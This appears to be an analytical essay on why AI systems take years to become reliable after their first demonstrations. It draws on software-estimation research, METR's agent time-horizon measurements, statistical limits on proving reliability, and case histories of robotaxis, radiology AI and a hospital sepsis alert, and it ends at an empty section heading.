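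Estimates of a project's total length must eventually improve, even if the manager learns nothing along the way. *Multiple estimates for the same project* (The Shape of Code, 2021), which reanalysed data from Landmark, points out that nobody can estimate a total shorter than the time already spent. If a project will take 20 months and has been running for 10, the lowest possible estimate is 10 months, so the actual length can be at most twice the estimate. After 16 months, it can be at most 1.25 times the estimate. An AI company that revises its launch date after a year of trials therefore deserves more trust only if it has learned something from the trials about the work that remains.

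A project can also run late when its developers estimate most tasks well. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, analysed a set of software tasks in which the median ratio of actual to estimated time was 1.0 and the mean was 1.81. Flyvbjerg and colleagues later found almost the same median and mean for project costs. Bernhardsson's explanation is that a one-week task can finish at most a week early but can finish many weeks late. Suppose a job consists of three such tasks, one after another, and each is as likely to beat its estimate as to miss it. The estimates add up to three weeks, but in Bernhardsson's model, with fairly high uncertainty, the job has only an even chance of being done in four. He had a single dataset and assumed that delays to different tasks are unrelated, but the arithmetic holds for any tasks that can run late by much more than they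 can finish early, and most AI products need a long series of such tasks.

### Why developers estimate too low

The Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) dismisses most academic work on software estimation because its datasets are tiny, and names Magne Jørgensen as the one person doing good research. Jørgensen's summary of the field, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014), puts the average overrun at about 30% and finds little sign of improvement since the 1980s. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their estimates of effort or time. That is more than the roughly half that went over budget in the 2022 study, perhaps partly because the older surveys also counted delays.

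Jørgensen's research also bears on whether overruns come from optimism, deception or selection. He reports that developers tend to underestimate when bidding against competitors, and that this tendency disappears or even reverses when they build software for their own employer. General optimism should affect both groups, while selection mainly affects bidders because clients tend to choose low bids. Deception would also fit, since bidders gain more from a low estimate than in-house teams do. For software, then, competition seems to matter more than general optimism. AI companies competing for investors and customers seem more like bidders than in-house teams.

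Estimates are also easy to influence. In an experiment that Jørgensen describes, experienced developers estimated the work needed for the same system. A control group averaged 456 hours. The researchers told a second group that the customer thought 1,000 hours was reasonable but knew very little about the work required, and that they should ignore the figure. They averaged 555 hours. A third group received the same warning with a figure of 50 hours, and averaged 99. None of the developers thought the customer's figure had affected them much. If a chief executive has already told the press that an AI product will be ready by summer, the engineers' forecast is no longer independent evidence.

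Developers give ranges that are too narrow, so asking them for a range does not solve the problem. Jørgensen recommends that they base the range on their past errors, a small version of reference class forecasting. Checklists and averages of independent estimates also help. He knows of no good method for very large projects, which have little relevant history to use.

### The projects missing from the record

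The 2022 sample probably makes software projects look safer than they are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached 367 firms and only 29 agreed to take part, and firms that keep good records and will share them may also run projects better. More importantly, the sample excludes cancelled projects. Jørgensen estimates that 10–20% of IT projects either never finish or bring their clients little or no benefit. Suppose 15% of projects never finish, and one in ten of the rest costs at least twice its budget. Then nearly a quarter of all projects started would end badly, compared with a tenth of those completed. The typical project would still cost fairly close to what was budgeted.

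Novelty adds to the risk. Many projects in the sample installed or adapted the kind of software that other organisations had already used successfully to manage supplies, staff or company finances. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that public-sector projects whose staff described them as unique were three times as likely to become extreme overruns. Some of those staff were probably wrong, and had failed to learn from similar projects. But a company trying to run the first unattended version of a service may be right to call its project unique. If it adds the average overrun of 80% to its budget, it will have set aside too much for a typical software project and far too little for one with an extreme overrun.

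## Why does each further gain in reliability take so long?

Karpathy based his rule that each nine takes equal work on his time at Tesla. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he guessed that his team had gained two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months, but he gave no measurements. The rule can't hold for every system, because each nine can take less work than the one before, the same work, or far more, depending on what causes the failures.

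### When every nine takes the same work

Each additional nine of reliability means preventing nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Suppose a travel assistant gets 90% of its bookings right. Its engineers have to prevent 9 failures in every 100 bookings to reach 99%, but only 0.9 more to reach 99.9%. The second step therefore takes as much work as the first only if each of its failures is ten times as hard to prevent.

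Each further gain in reliability takes a long time if every month of work removes the same share of the remaining failures. If a system starts with a 10% failure rate and engineers remove a fifth of the remaining failures each month, its failure rate after n months is 10% × 0.8^n. The rate falls to 1% after about 10 months, to 0.1% after 21 and to 0.01% after 31.

Each further nine would take less work than the last if the failures came from a few equally common faults. If ten faults each spoil 1% of bookings, and the engineers fix one a month, the first nine months take the assistant from 90% to 99% reliability and the tenth month removes every remaining failure. Each further nine takes more work than the last if most of the remaining faults are so rare that the engineers struggle to find them. Karpathy's rule lies between these cases.

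### How small errors add up in long tasks

An agent's task usually consists of many steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If the agent gets each step right with probability q, and errors are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability q^n. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it needs a q of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%, which means cutting its error rate per step from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. An agent that moves from 10-step tasks to 1,000-step tasks also needs an error rate per step about 100 times lower to keep the same overall success rate.

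This calculation assumes that the agent can't recover from a bad step. Suppose it checks each step and retries once if it finds an error. With a perfect check, a step goes wrong only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 steps, and the agent completes 99% of its 100-step tasks. If the check catches only nine errors in ten, the agent still completes about 90% of them. Checking can add as much reliability as a far better model would.

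Retries do little if the agent fails the same way each time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to check each one, it would probably have finished only about two-thirds of the tasks. An agent also can't retry a step it can't undo, such as cancelling a customer's last available flight.

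Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) compared 31 failed runs by an agent using an older GPT-4 model with 32 runs by one using a newer model. The newer agent was markedly better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that had already failed. The sample is small, and the agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback, which is also where an agent would find it hard to check its own work.

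Simple compounding can also make long tasks look too easy, because it assumes that a step is no harder inside a long task than inside a short one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this assumption in four experiments on two openly available models. Each model attempted the same artificial problem at two lengths, one twice as long as the other, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, average accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in its prompt. The size of the drop may not carry over to real work, but a developer can't assume that a per-step success rate measured on short tasks will hold on long ones.

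### The half-life of an agent

Most real work doesn't divide into countable steps, so METR measures the length of a task by how long a person needs for it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it in three stages:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
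2. It runs the agent on each task, normally six times.
3. It fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent may finish them in minutes. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

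The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If T is the half-life, the success rate on a task of length t is

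success rate = (1/2)^(t ÷ T)

Solving this for t gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability p:

t = T × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For 99% success, a task can be at most about 1/69 as long as the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99.9%, the limit is about 1/693. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of up to about nine minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of up to about 52 seconds.

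The same formula shows how much an agent must improve to do one job reliably. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a one-hour task half the time. To complete it 99% of the time, the agent needs a half-life of 69 hours, which takes 6.1 doublings. Each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) requires a half-life about ten times as long, or another 3.3 doublings. If half-lives double at a steady pace, each additional nine will take about the same amount of time.

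This matches Karpathy's rule if we measure the time each extra nine of reliability takes, but it may not if we measure the work. AI companies have been putting more money and computing power into successive models, so each nine may take more work than the last even if the nines arrive at regular intervals.

Measured on the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, an agent would take about 26 months to go from 50% to 99% reliability on a fixed task, and another 14 months for each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%). At the older pace of seven months per doubling, these times would be 43 and 23 months.

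These intervals are rough. When METR (2026) announced the new tasks, it described its margins of error as very wide, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Progress may also have sped up since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. If the horizon now doubles every two months, each later nine will take about seven months.

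The intervals also apply to METR's tasks, which are tidier than most jobs. Naam (2026) estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work. That difference is five doublings, or nearly two years at 131 days per doubling.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

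success rate = (1/2)^((t ÷ T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life formula. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has not failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every agent, typically about 0.6, and a k of about 0.37 for human professionals.

A lower k improves an agent's chances on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worsens them on shorter ones. An agent reaches 99% reliability only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon, so a lower k further shortens the tasks it can do that reliably. The table compares the two formulas for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The last two rows assume that the horizon doubles every 131 days and that k doesn't change.

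| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Time to go from 50% to 99% on a fixed task | 26 months | 44 months |
| Time for each later nine | 14 months | 24 months |

Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were between a quarter and a sixth as long as their 50% horizons. For the agent in the table, that would be 1.7 to 2.5 hours, between the values in the two columns. There is no comparable check at 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's curve fits the existing data slightly better than Hamilton's but, as Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply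 uncertain".

METR still expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so. In its original data, the two doubled every 204 and 207 days. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. METR (2026) acknowledges that the two estimates are not fully independent, because they come from a single curve with only two adjustable parameters.

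An agent may not, however, become less likely to fail as a task goes on, because the same pattern can arise if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent then completes 73% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard and the failure rate were constant, it would complete 8% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 38% of them, almost all easy ones. The failure rate therefore seems to fall over time, even though it is constant within every task.

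Ord raised this possibility in his 2025 paper. Zhao has since proved that curves like METR's and Hamilton's, however precisely measured, cannot rule out even a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between the explanations, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own, which was not the case in Zhao's experiments.

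The answer matters to a company that wants to use the agent soon. If differences between tasks explain the pattern, and the company can recognise the hard tasks, it can give them to a person. In the example, the agent's success rate on the remaining one-hour tasks would then rise from 73% to 97%, even though the agent itself had not improved. If the agent fails unpredictably near the start of every task, the company has to wait for a better agent.

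### Faults too rare to find

Karpathy said that when a product is used in the real world, developers find many separate "pockets of behavior that need patching". They tend to find the common ones first. In 1,000 test bookings, a fault that spoils one booking in 100 will almost certainly appear, while a fault that spoils one in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing. After n tests, developers have therefore found nearly all the faults much more common than one in n, and almost none that are much rarer.

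How quickly the assistant improves then depends on how many rare faults it has. Suppose that faults which are ten times as rare are also about three times as numerous (more exactly, √10 times). As a group, they cause about a third as many failures. Ten times as much testing therefore reduces the failure rate to about a third, and 100 times as much reduces it to a tenth. In general,

remaining failure rate = C × n^(−b)

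where C is a constant and b depends on the mix of faults. In this example b is 0.5. Each nine multiplies the total testing by 10^(1/b), which is 100 when b is 0.5 and 10 when b is 1.

If the assistant reaches 90% after 1,000 test bookings and b is 0.5, it will reach 99% after 100,000 bookings, 99.9% after 10 million and 99.99% after a billion. At 10,000 bookings a day, those totals take 10 days, 2.7 years and 274 years. This assumes the engineers repair every fault they see and never create a new one.

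Edward Adams, a researcher at IBM, studied this problem in 1984, when IBM had to decide which faults to repair before customers ran into them. He modelled software problems as coming from many faults, each occurring at its own rate. Most of the benefit of repairing faults in advance came from a relatively small number of frequent ones, which users found early in a product's life. Adams concluded that once the code had seen some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer would do better to wait for a problem and then have it repaired. Each repair could introduce an error, and most faults that users found that late were unlikely to trouble that customer again.

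His results support the general picture of a few common faults and many rare ones, but they don't show that b is 0.5 for AI systems. An AI system may do better than the formula predicts, because retraining it on one failure may also prevent similar ones. It may do worse if the retraining damages something that used to work.

Karpathy's rule can hold even when faults are rare, if testing grows fast enough. When b is 0.5 and total bookings grow tenfold every year, the assistant gains a nine every two years. A popular product may attract customers that quickly for a while, though no company can hire testers at that rate. Companies therefore have a good reason to launch early with human supervision, since customers then supply the rare cases while staff catch the errors.

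### Showing that a system is reliable

Even a system that is already reliable enough needs testing before anyone can know it. Suppose the travel company wants evidence that its assistant makes a serious error in fewer than one booking in 1,000. It runs n trial bookings and sees no serious error. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

To claim with the conventional 95% confidence that a system's rate of serious errors is below a limit p, a company needs about 3/p trials with no serious errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the system's error rate were exactly p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n trials would be about e^(−pn), which falls to about 5% when pn reaches 3. For a limit of one in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 clean trials, and a single serious error raises that number to about 4,700. Each further nine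 of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, requires ten times as many trials.

The assistant also has to be considerably better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, it will get through 3,000 trials without an error only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its error rate has to be about one in 28,000.

This is practical for ordinary booking errors. The assistant makes 3,000 bookings in less than a third of a day, and clerks can check them in 150 hours. It is much harder for rare disasters. Testing alone could support the US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours only if 1,000 aircraft flew day and night for over 340 years without such an error.

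Self-driving cars are between these extremes. When the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied their safety in 2016, American drivers had a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to demonstrate a rate that low. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from RAND's analysis. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

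Those miles would show only that the cars were no worse than people. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20% either way, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, found that some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

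The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument about critical software in 1993. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then watches a system run for s hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is s ÷ (s + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For a 99% chance of lasting another 1,000, the engineer would need to have watched it run for 99,000 hours without a failure.

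An engineer who has other evidence that a system is reliable can do less testing. If similar systems have proved safe, or if an analysis of the design rules out some kinds of failure, very high failure rates are no longer as likely as low ones. That evidence has to be good, though, because the engineer's conclusion now depends mostly on it.

Strigini also supports RAND's conclusion in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He points out that the calculation assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. AI companies break this assumption whenever they update a model. If the travel company replaces its model every month, each version handles about 300,000 bookings, which is enough to support a claimed error rate of one in 100,000 at best. Evidence from earlier versions remains useful only to the extent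 that the new version fails in the same ways.

### When a new model removes many faults at once

A developer can also improve an AI system by replacing the underlying model instead of patching faults one at a time. Suppose the travel assistant fails on 1,000 rare kinds of request, 900 of them because its model misreads unusual dates. Testers might need decades to find all 900. A model that reads dates correctly would fix them all at once, including those no tester has found. If those 900 cause nine-tenths of the failures, that one release cuts the failure rate to a tenth, which adds a nine to the assistant's reliability.

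This is the strongest reason to expect the last gains in reliability to come faster than they would through testing and patching, and METR's data give it some support. Ord notes that newer models have lower failure rates at every stage of a task, which looks more like a broad improvement than a series of patches. Patel doubts, for similar reasons, that other AI systems will take as long as self-driving.

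However, k has stayed near 0.6 as models have improved. If that continues, the 99% horizon will grow only in proportion to the 50% horizon, and each further nine will take about as long as the table shows. The intervals will shrink only if the horizon doubles faster or new models become more consistent on short tasks.

A better model also doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to show that it is better. To show an error rate of one in 10,000, the travel company needs 30,000 bookings without an error, which takes three days of business and 1,500 hours of checking. It could do that for every new model. However good the model, no developer could show that it meets a limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours without strong evidence from something other than testing.

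## What happened when self-driving cars and medical AI left the demonstration stage?

Waymo's driverless taxis were giving "over half a million" rides a week in mid-November 2026, according to a company statement quoted by the forecasting site FutureSearch. The public first rode without a driver in 2020, 25 years after a cross-country demonstration and three years later than one of Google's founders had forecast. In medicine, software could grade photographs of the eye about as well as specialists by 2016, but a doctor still checks the output of most medical AI in use today.

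### Thirty years of forecasts about driving

| Date | Demonstration or forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A minivan steers itself for 98% of a drive across the United States. Its makers expect full autonomy in 10–20 years. | The first driverless rides open to the public came after 25 years. |
| 2004 | Fifteen driverless vehicles start a 142-mile desert race. | The best one travelled 7.5 miles. |
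| 2005 | The race is held again over 132 miles. | Five vehicles finished. |
| 2007 | Eleven driverless vehicles race through staged city traffic. | Six finished. Public rides came 13 years later. |
| 2012 | Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expects people to experience driverless cars within five years. | It took eight years. |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, aims to spare his son a driving test in four and a half years. | Public rides began after five and a half years, in one metropolitan area. |
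| 2019 | Elon Musk forecasts more than a million Tesla robotaxis within the next year. | Rides without a safety monitor began in 2026. Tesla had just over 200 such cars that September. |
| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public around Phoenix, Arizona. | It reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026. |
| 2025 | Waymo expects a million rides a week by the end of 2026. | It had announced "over half a million" by mid-November. |

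The 98% in the first row refers only to steering. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) reports that the minivan steered itself for 2,800 of 2,850 miles while the two researchers on board handled the throttle and brake. They also had to take the wheel on fresh tarmac without lane markings and in low sun or shadows. Twenty years after that trip, a car from the supplier Delphi did 99% of its own driving between San Francisco and New York. The percentage rose by only one point even though the second car handled much more of the driving, so it was a poor measure of progress.

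Rapid progress in the races gave better grounds for expecting a product soon. Five vehicles finished a race 18 months after one that nobody finished, according to DARPA (2014), the US military research agency that organised the races. Two years after that, robots were merging into traffic and obeying traffic rules. But the winner of the 2007 race drove for just over four hours, too short a time to meet many rare situations.

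Brin made his forecast the day California's governor signed a bill on driverless cars, saying you could "count on one hand" the years until people would get to try the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). If that means five years at most, the overrun ratio was 1.6, about the same as for the Canadian students and their theses. The ratio was higher if "people" means more than residents of a few Phoenix suburbs. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was giving only 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Measured to that date, the ratio was 2.3.

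Urmson's date was mainly a target. He told a TED audience that his team was "committed to making sure" his son would not take a driving test, and Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) presented the same aim as his motivation. But when a reporter asked how soon people might be able to buy such a car, he indicated about four years (Fortune, 2015). That was closer to a forecast, and it was wrong about both the product and the date, since Waymo runs taxis and does not sell cars to the public.

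Musk's forecasts missed by more. In October 2016 he told reporters that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla did not show such a drive by then. He made the robotaxi forecast to investors in April 2019. Even if "next year" meant the last day of 2020, the first rides without a monitor took four times as long as he had forecast. His later forecasts were more accurate. Throughout the autumn of 2025 he promised to remove the monitors by the end of the year, according to the news site Electrek, and in December he said driverless rides in Austin were about three weeks away. They began on 22 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), though with only "a few" cars.

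### The service in late 2026

Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). By November it was in 15 metropolitan areas. The most precise ride figures, from California's regulator, show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the weekly peak in April.

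Waymo (2025) said it was "on a path" to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It announced more than 400,000 a week in February and 500,000 in March, then gave no higher figure for eight months. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relays estimates that Waymo has at least 3,800 cars nationally, about 2,100 of them in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere are as busy as those in California, scaling up the state's ride numbers gives a rough national total of 650,000 a week in September. Cars in newer cities are probably less busy, so Waymo is likely to end the year at half to two-thirds of its goal.

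Waymo's driverless cars have a strong safety record. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars had about 3, or 95% fewer. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% rarer. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had earlier found a reduction of 85% over 7.14 million miles, so the advantage has lasted as the mileage grew 38-fold.

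Waymo did the calculation itself, but it used crash reports that outsiders can obtain. The human figures cover surface streets and exclude freeways, which is a bigger limitation. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on those roads, but weak evidence about roads where the cars have driven little.

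Tesla's driverless service is much smaller. In June its cars could operate without monitors across the whole Austin area, but Quartz put that fleet's peak size at 25 vehicles. By September Tesla had more than 200 unsupervised cars across six cities in two states, Texas and Florida, according to figures The Texas Tribune (2026) took from a monitoring site. The Next Web's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor* reports that Musk wanted the service in a dozen states by the end of the year.

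### Why driving took so long

Rare situations probably explain more of the delay than anything else. Waymo's cars can drive on ordinary freeways, but they still struggle with construction closures and have repeatedly driven into them. The company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and in June filed a recall describing more than a dozen such incidents. It then changed its software and resumed freeway rides at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from freeways, and that the company stopped freeway rides in every state.

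A human driver who has seen a few lines of cones will usually recognise a closed lane anywhere. Waymo had a list of failures, issued a recall and worked on the problem for several months, but its repair still missed cases. Construction zones differ in their layout, signs and workers, so what looks like one fault may be many. The regulator based its ban on one type of failure and not on the overall crash rate, so a good average record does not protect a service with a conspicuous weakness from being banned.

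Proving safety added further delay, because a careful company expands only as evidence accumulates, and a small fleet accumulates it slowly. Three years after opening to the public, Waymo had driven only the 7.14 million miles that Kusano and colleagues analysed. RAND had calculated that 275 million were needed to support a claim about deaths. Waymo came close to that distance only in mid-2026. At its November pace of six million miles a week, it would drive 275 million miles in about 46 weeks.

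Regulation seems to have cost months more often than years. The expansion to San Diego had the following timetable:

1. The DMV approved driverless operation over a wider area on 21 November 2025. Waymo then forecast its first San Diego riders for mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.
2. Waymo applied on 28 January to California's Public Utilities Commission, which controls paid passenger services, and added to its application on 15 May.
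3. The CPUC (2026) approved the request on 14 August.
4. Waymo opened to the public on 1 September.

The second approval came almost nine months after the first, though Waymo waited two of those months before applying. The state's minimum test distances are a smaller obstacle. For light vehicles, they are 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish each phase in 50 days.

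Permits were probably not the main cause of delay for driverless cars, although Google evidently considered regulation a serious obstacle when it asked Congress in 2016 to let federal officials clear a path for them. Waymo launched first in Arizona and Tesla in Texas, both states with lax rules, yet neither company had a driverless public service ready by its early target dates.

Remote assistance let Waymo start service before its cars could handle every situation alone. A car can request advice from a member of staff when its software is uncertain how to proceed. Hubbard reports that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 times for every 100 rides or once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo does not yet fully meet a strict definition of dependable service, which requires operating with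 no expert standing by.

Helping the cars takes much less labour than driving them. If each stop needs two minutes of attention, California's stops require about 59 hours of work a day, for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars. But the company needs enough staff for the worst hour, not just the average one, because errors that are normally independent can happen all at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long for an answer and blocked traffic.

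The cost of each vehicle has affected fleet size more than when companies began service. The laser sensor, or lidar, that became standard after the DARPA races cost $75,000 in 2007, and R&D World puts the current price of lidar at $150. If a driverless taxi costs $100,000 more than an ordinary one and lasts five years, the extra cost is about $2.30 a ride at 24 rides a day, roughly what Waymo's California cars manage, and $5.50 at ten rides a day. Empty driving makes that cost harder to recover, and 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no passenger. Cheaper hardware was not enough to get a company into service early. Tesla's cameras cost less than Waymo's sensors, but Tesla began driverless service five years later.

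Accidents have ended self-driving programmes. Uber stopped its road tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and sold the division two years later. Cruise, owned by General Motors, won permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

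The crash showed that the car could fail to recognise a person underneath it, a technical fault that engineers could have repaired in weeks. Cruise could not regain its regulators' trust that quickly, and better average performance would not have helped much. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies now hold permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58.

### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

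Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have now passed. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025. Average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would have had no newly trained radiologists from around 2021, while demand was growing.

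Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The distinction is fair, because radiologists also choose which scan a patient needs, supervise it and discuss the result with other doctors. Mousa cites a study in which reading images took up 36% of their time. Software that halved the reading time would therefore free about 18% of a radiologist's day, which hospitals could use to scan more people.

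Even the image analysis worked less well at new hospitals than test scores suggested. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from two sources, then tested it on new X-rays from the same sources and from a third (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.93 on X-rays from the original two sources and 0.82 on those from the third.

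Part of the reason was that 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of those from the other. A model could therefore do well by recognising where an X-ray came from, and the model in the study could do this almost perfectly. Ranking every patient at the first hospital above every patient at the second would have given an AUC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it would not help to identify pneumonia at a third hospital. Training on more X-rays from the first two would raise the test score without removing the problem, so a hospital needs to trial a model on its own patients, however high the published accuracy.

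AI has made more progress where radiologists remain in charge. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide whether each scan needed one reader or two. This cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, and they found at least as many cancers. A person still looked at every scan, so AI succeeded under supervision without replacing radiologists in the way Hinton had described.

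### A sepsis alert that arrived too early

Hundreds of American hospitals had an AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly, before independent researchers published a large test of it. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, offered the alert, and its own information gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

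In every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients developed sepsis. The software raised an alert for 181 patients, but only 22 of them had sepsis, and it missed the other 44 cases. A nurse would therefore have checked about eight patients for each real case, and could not have assumed that patients without an alert were free of sepsis. Busy staff also learn to ignore alerts that are usually wrong.

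Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the software to the hospital, which the company recommends doing. The lack of tuning may explain some of the shortfall, but Epic also conceded by making this objection that the software was not ready to use on arrival. Each hospital would have to tune the software with its own data and test it, then repeat some of that work when its patients or procedures changed. A medical alert may need this work at hundreds of hospitals.

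A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the alert's accuracy depended on when in a patient's stay it was measured. When the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, the alert ranked patients with sepsis above others 87% of the time. This fell to 53%, hardly better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The software seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so much of its accuracy came too late to help.

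### Eye screening in Thai clinics

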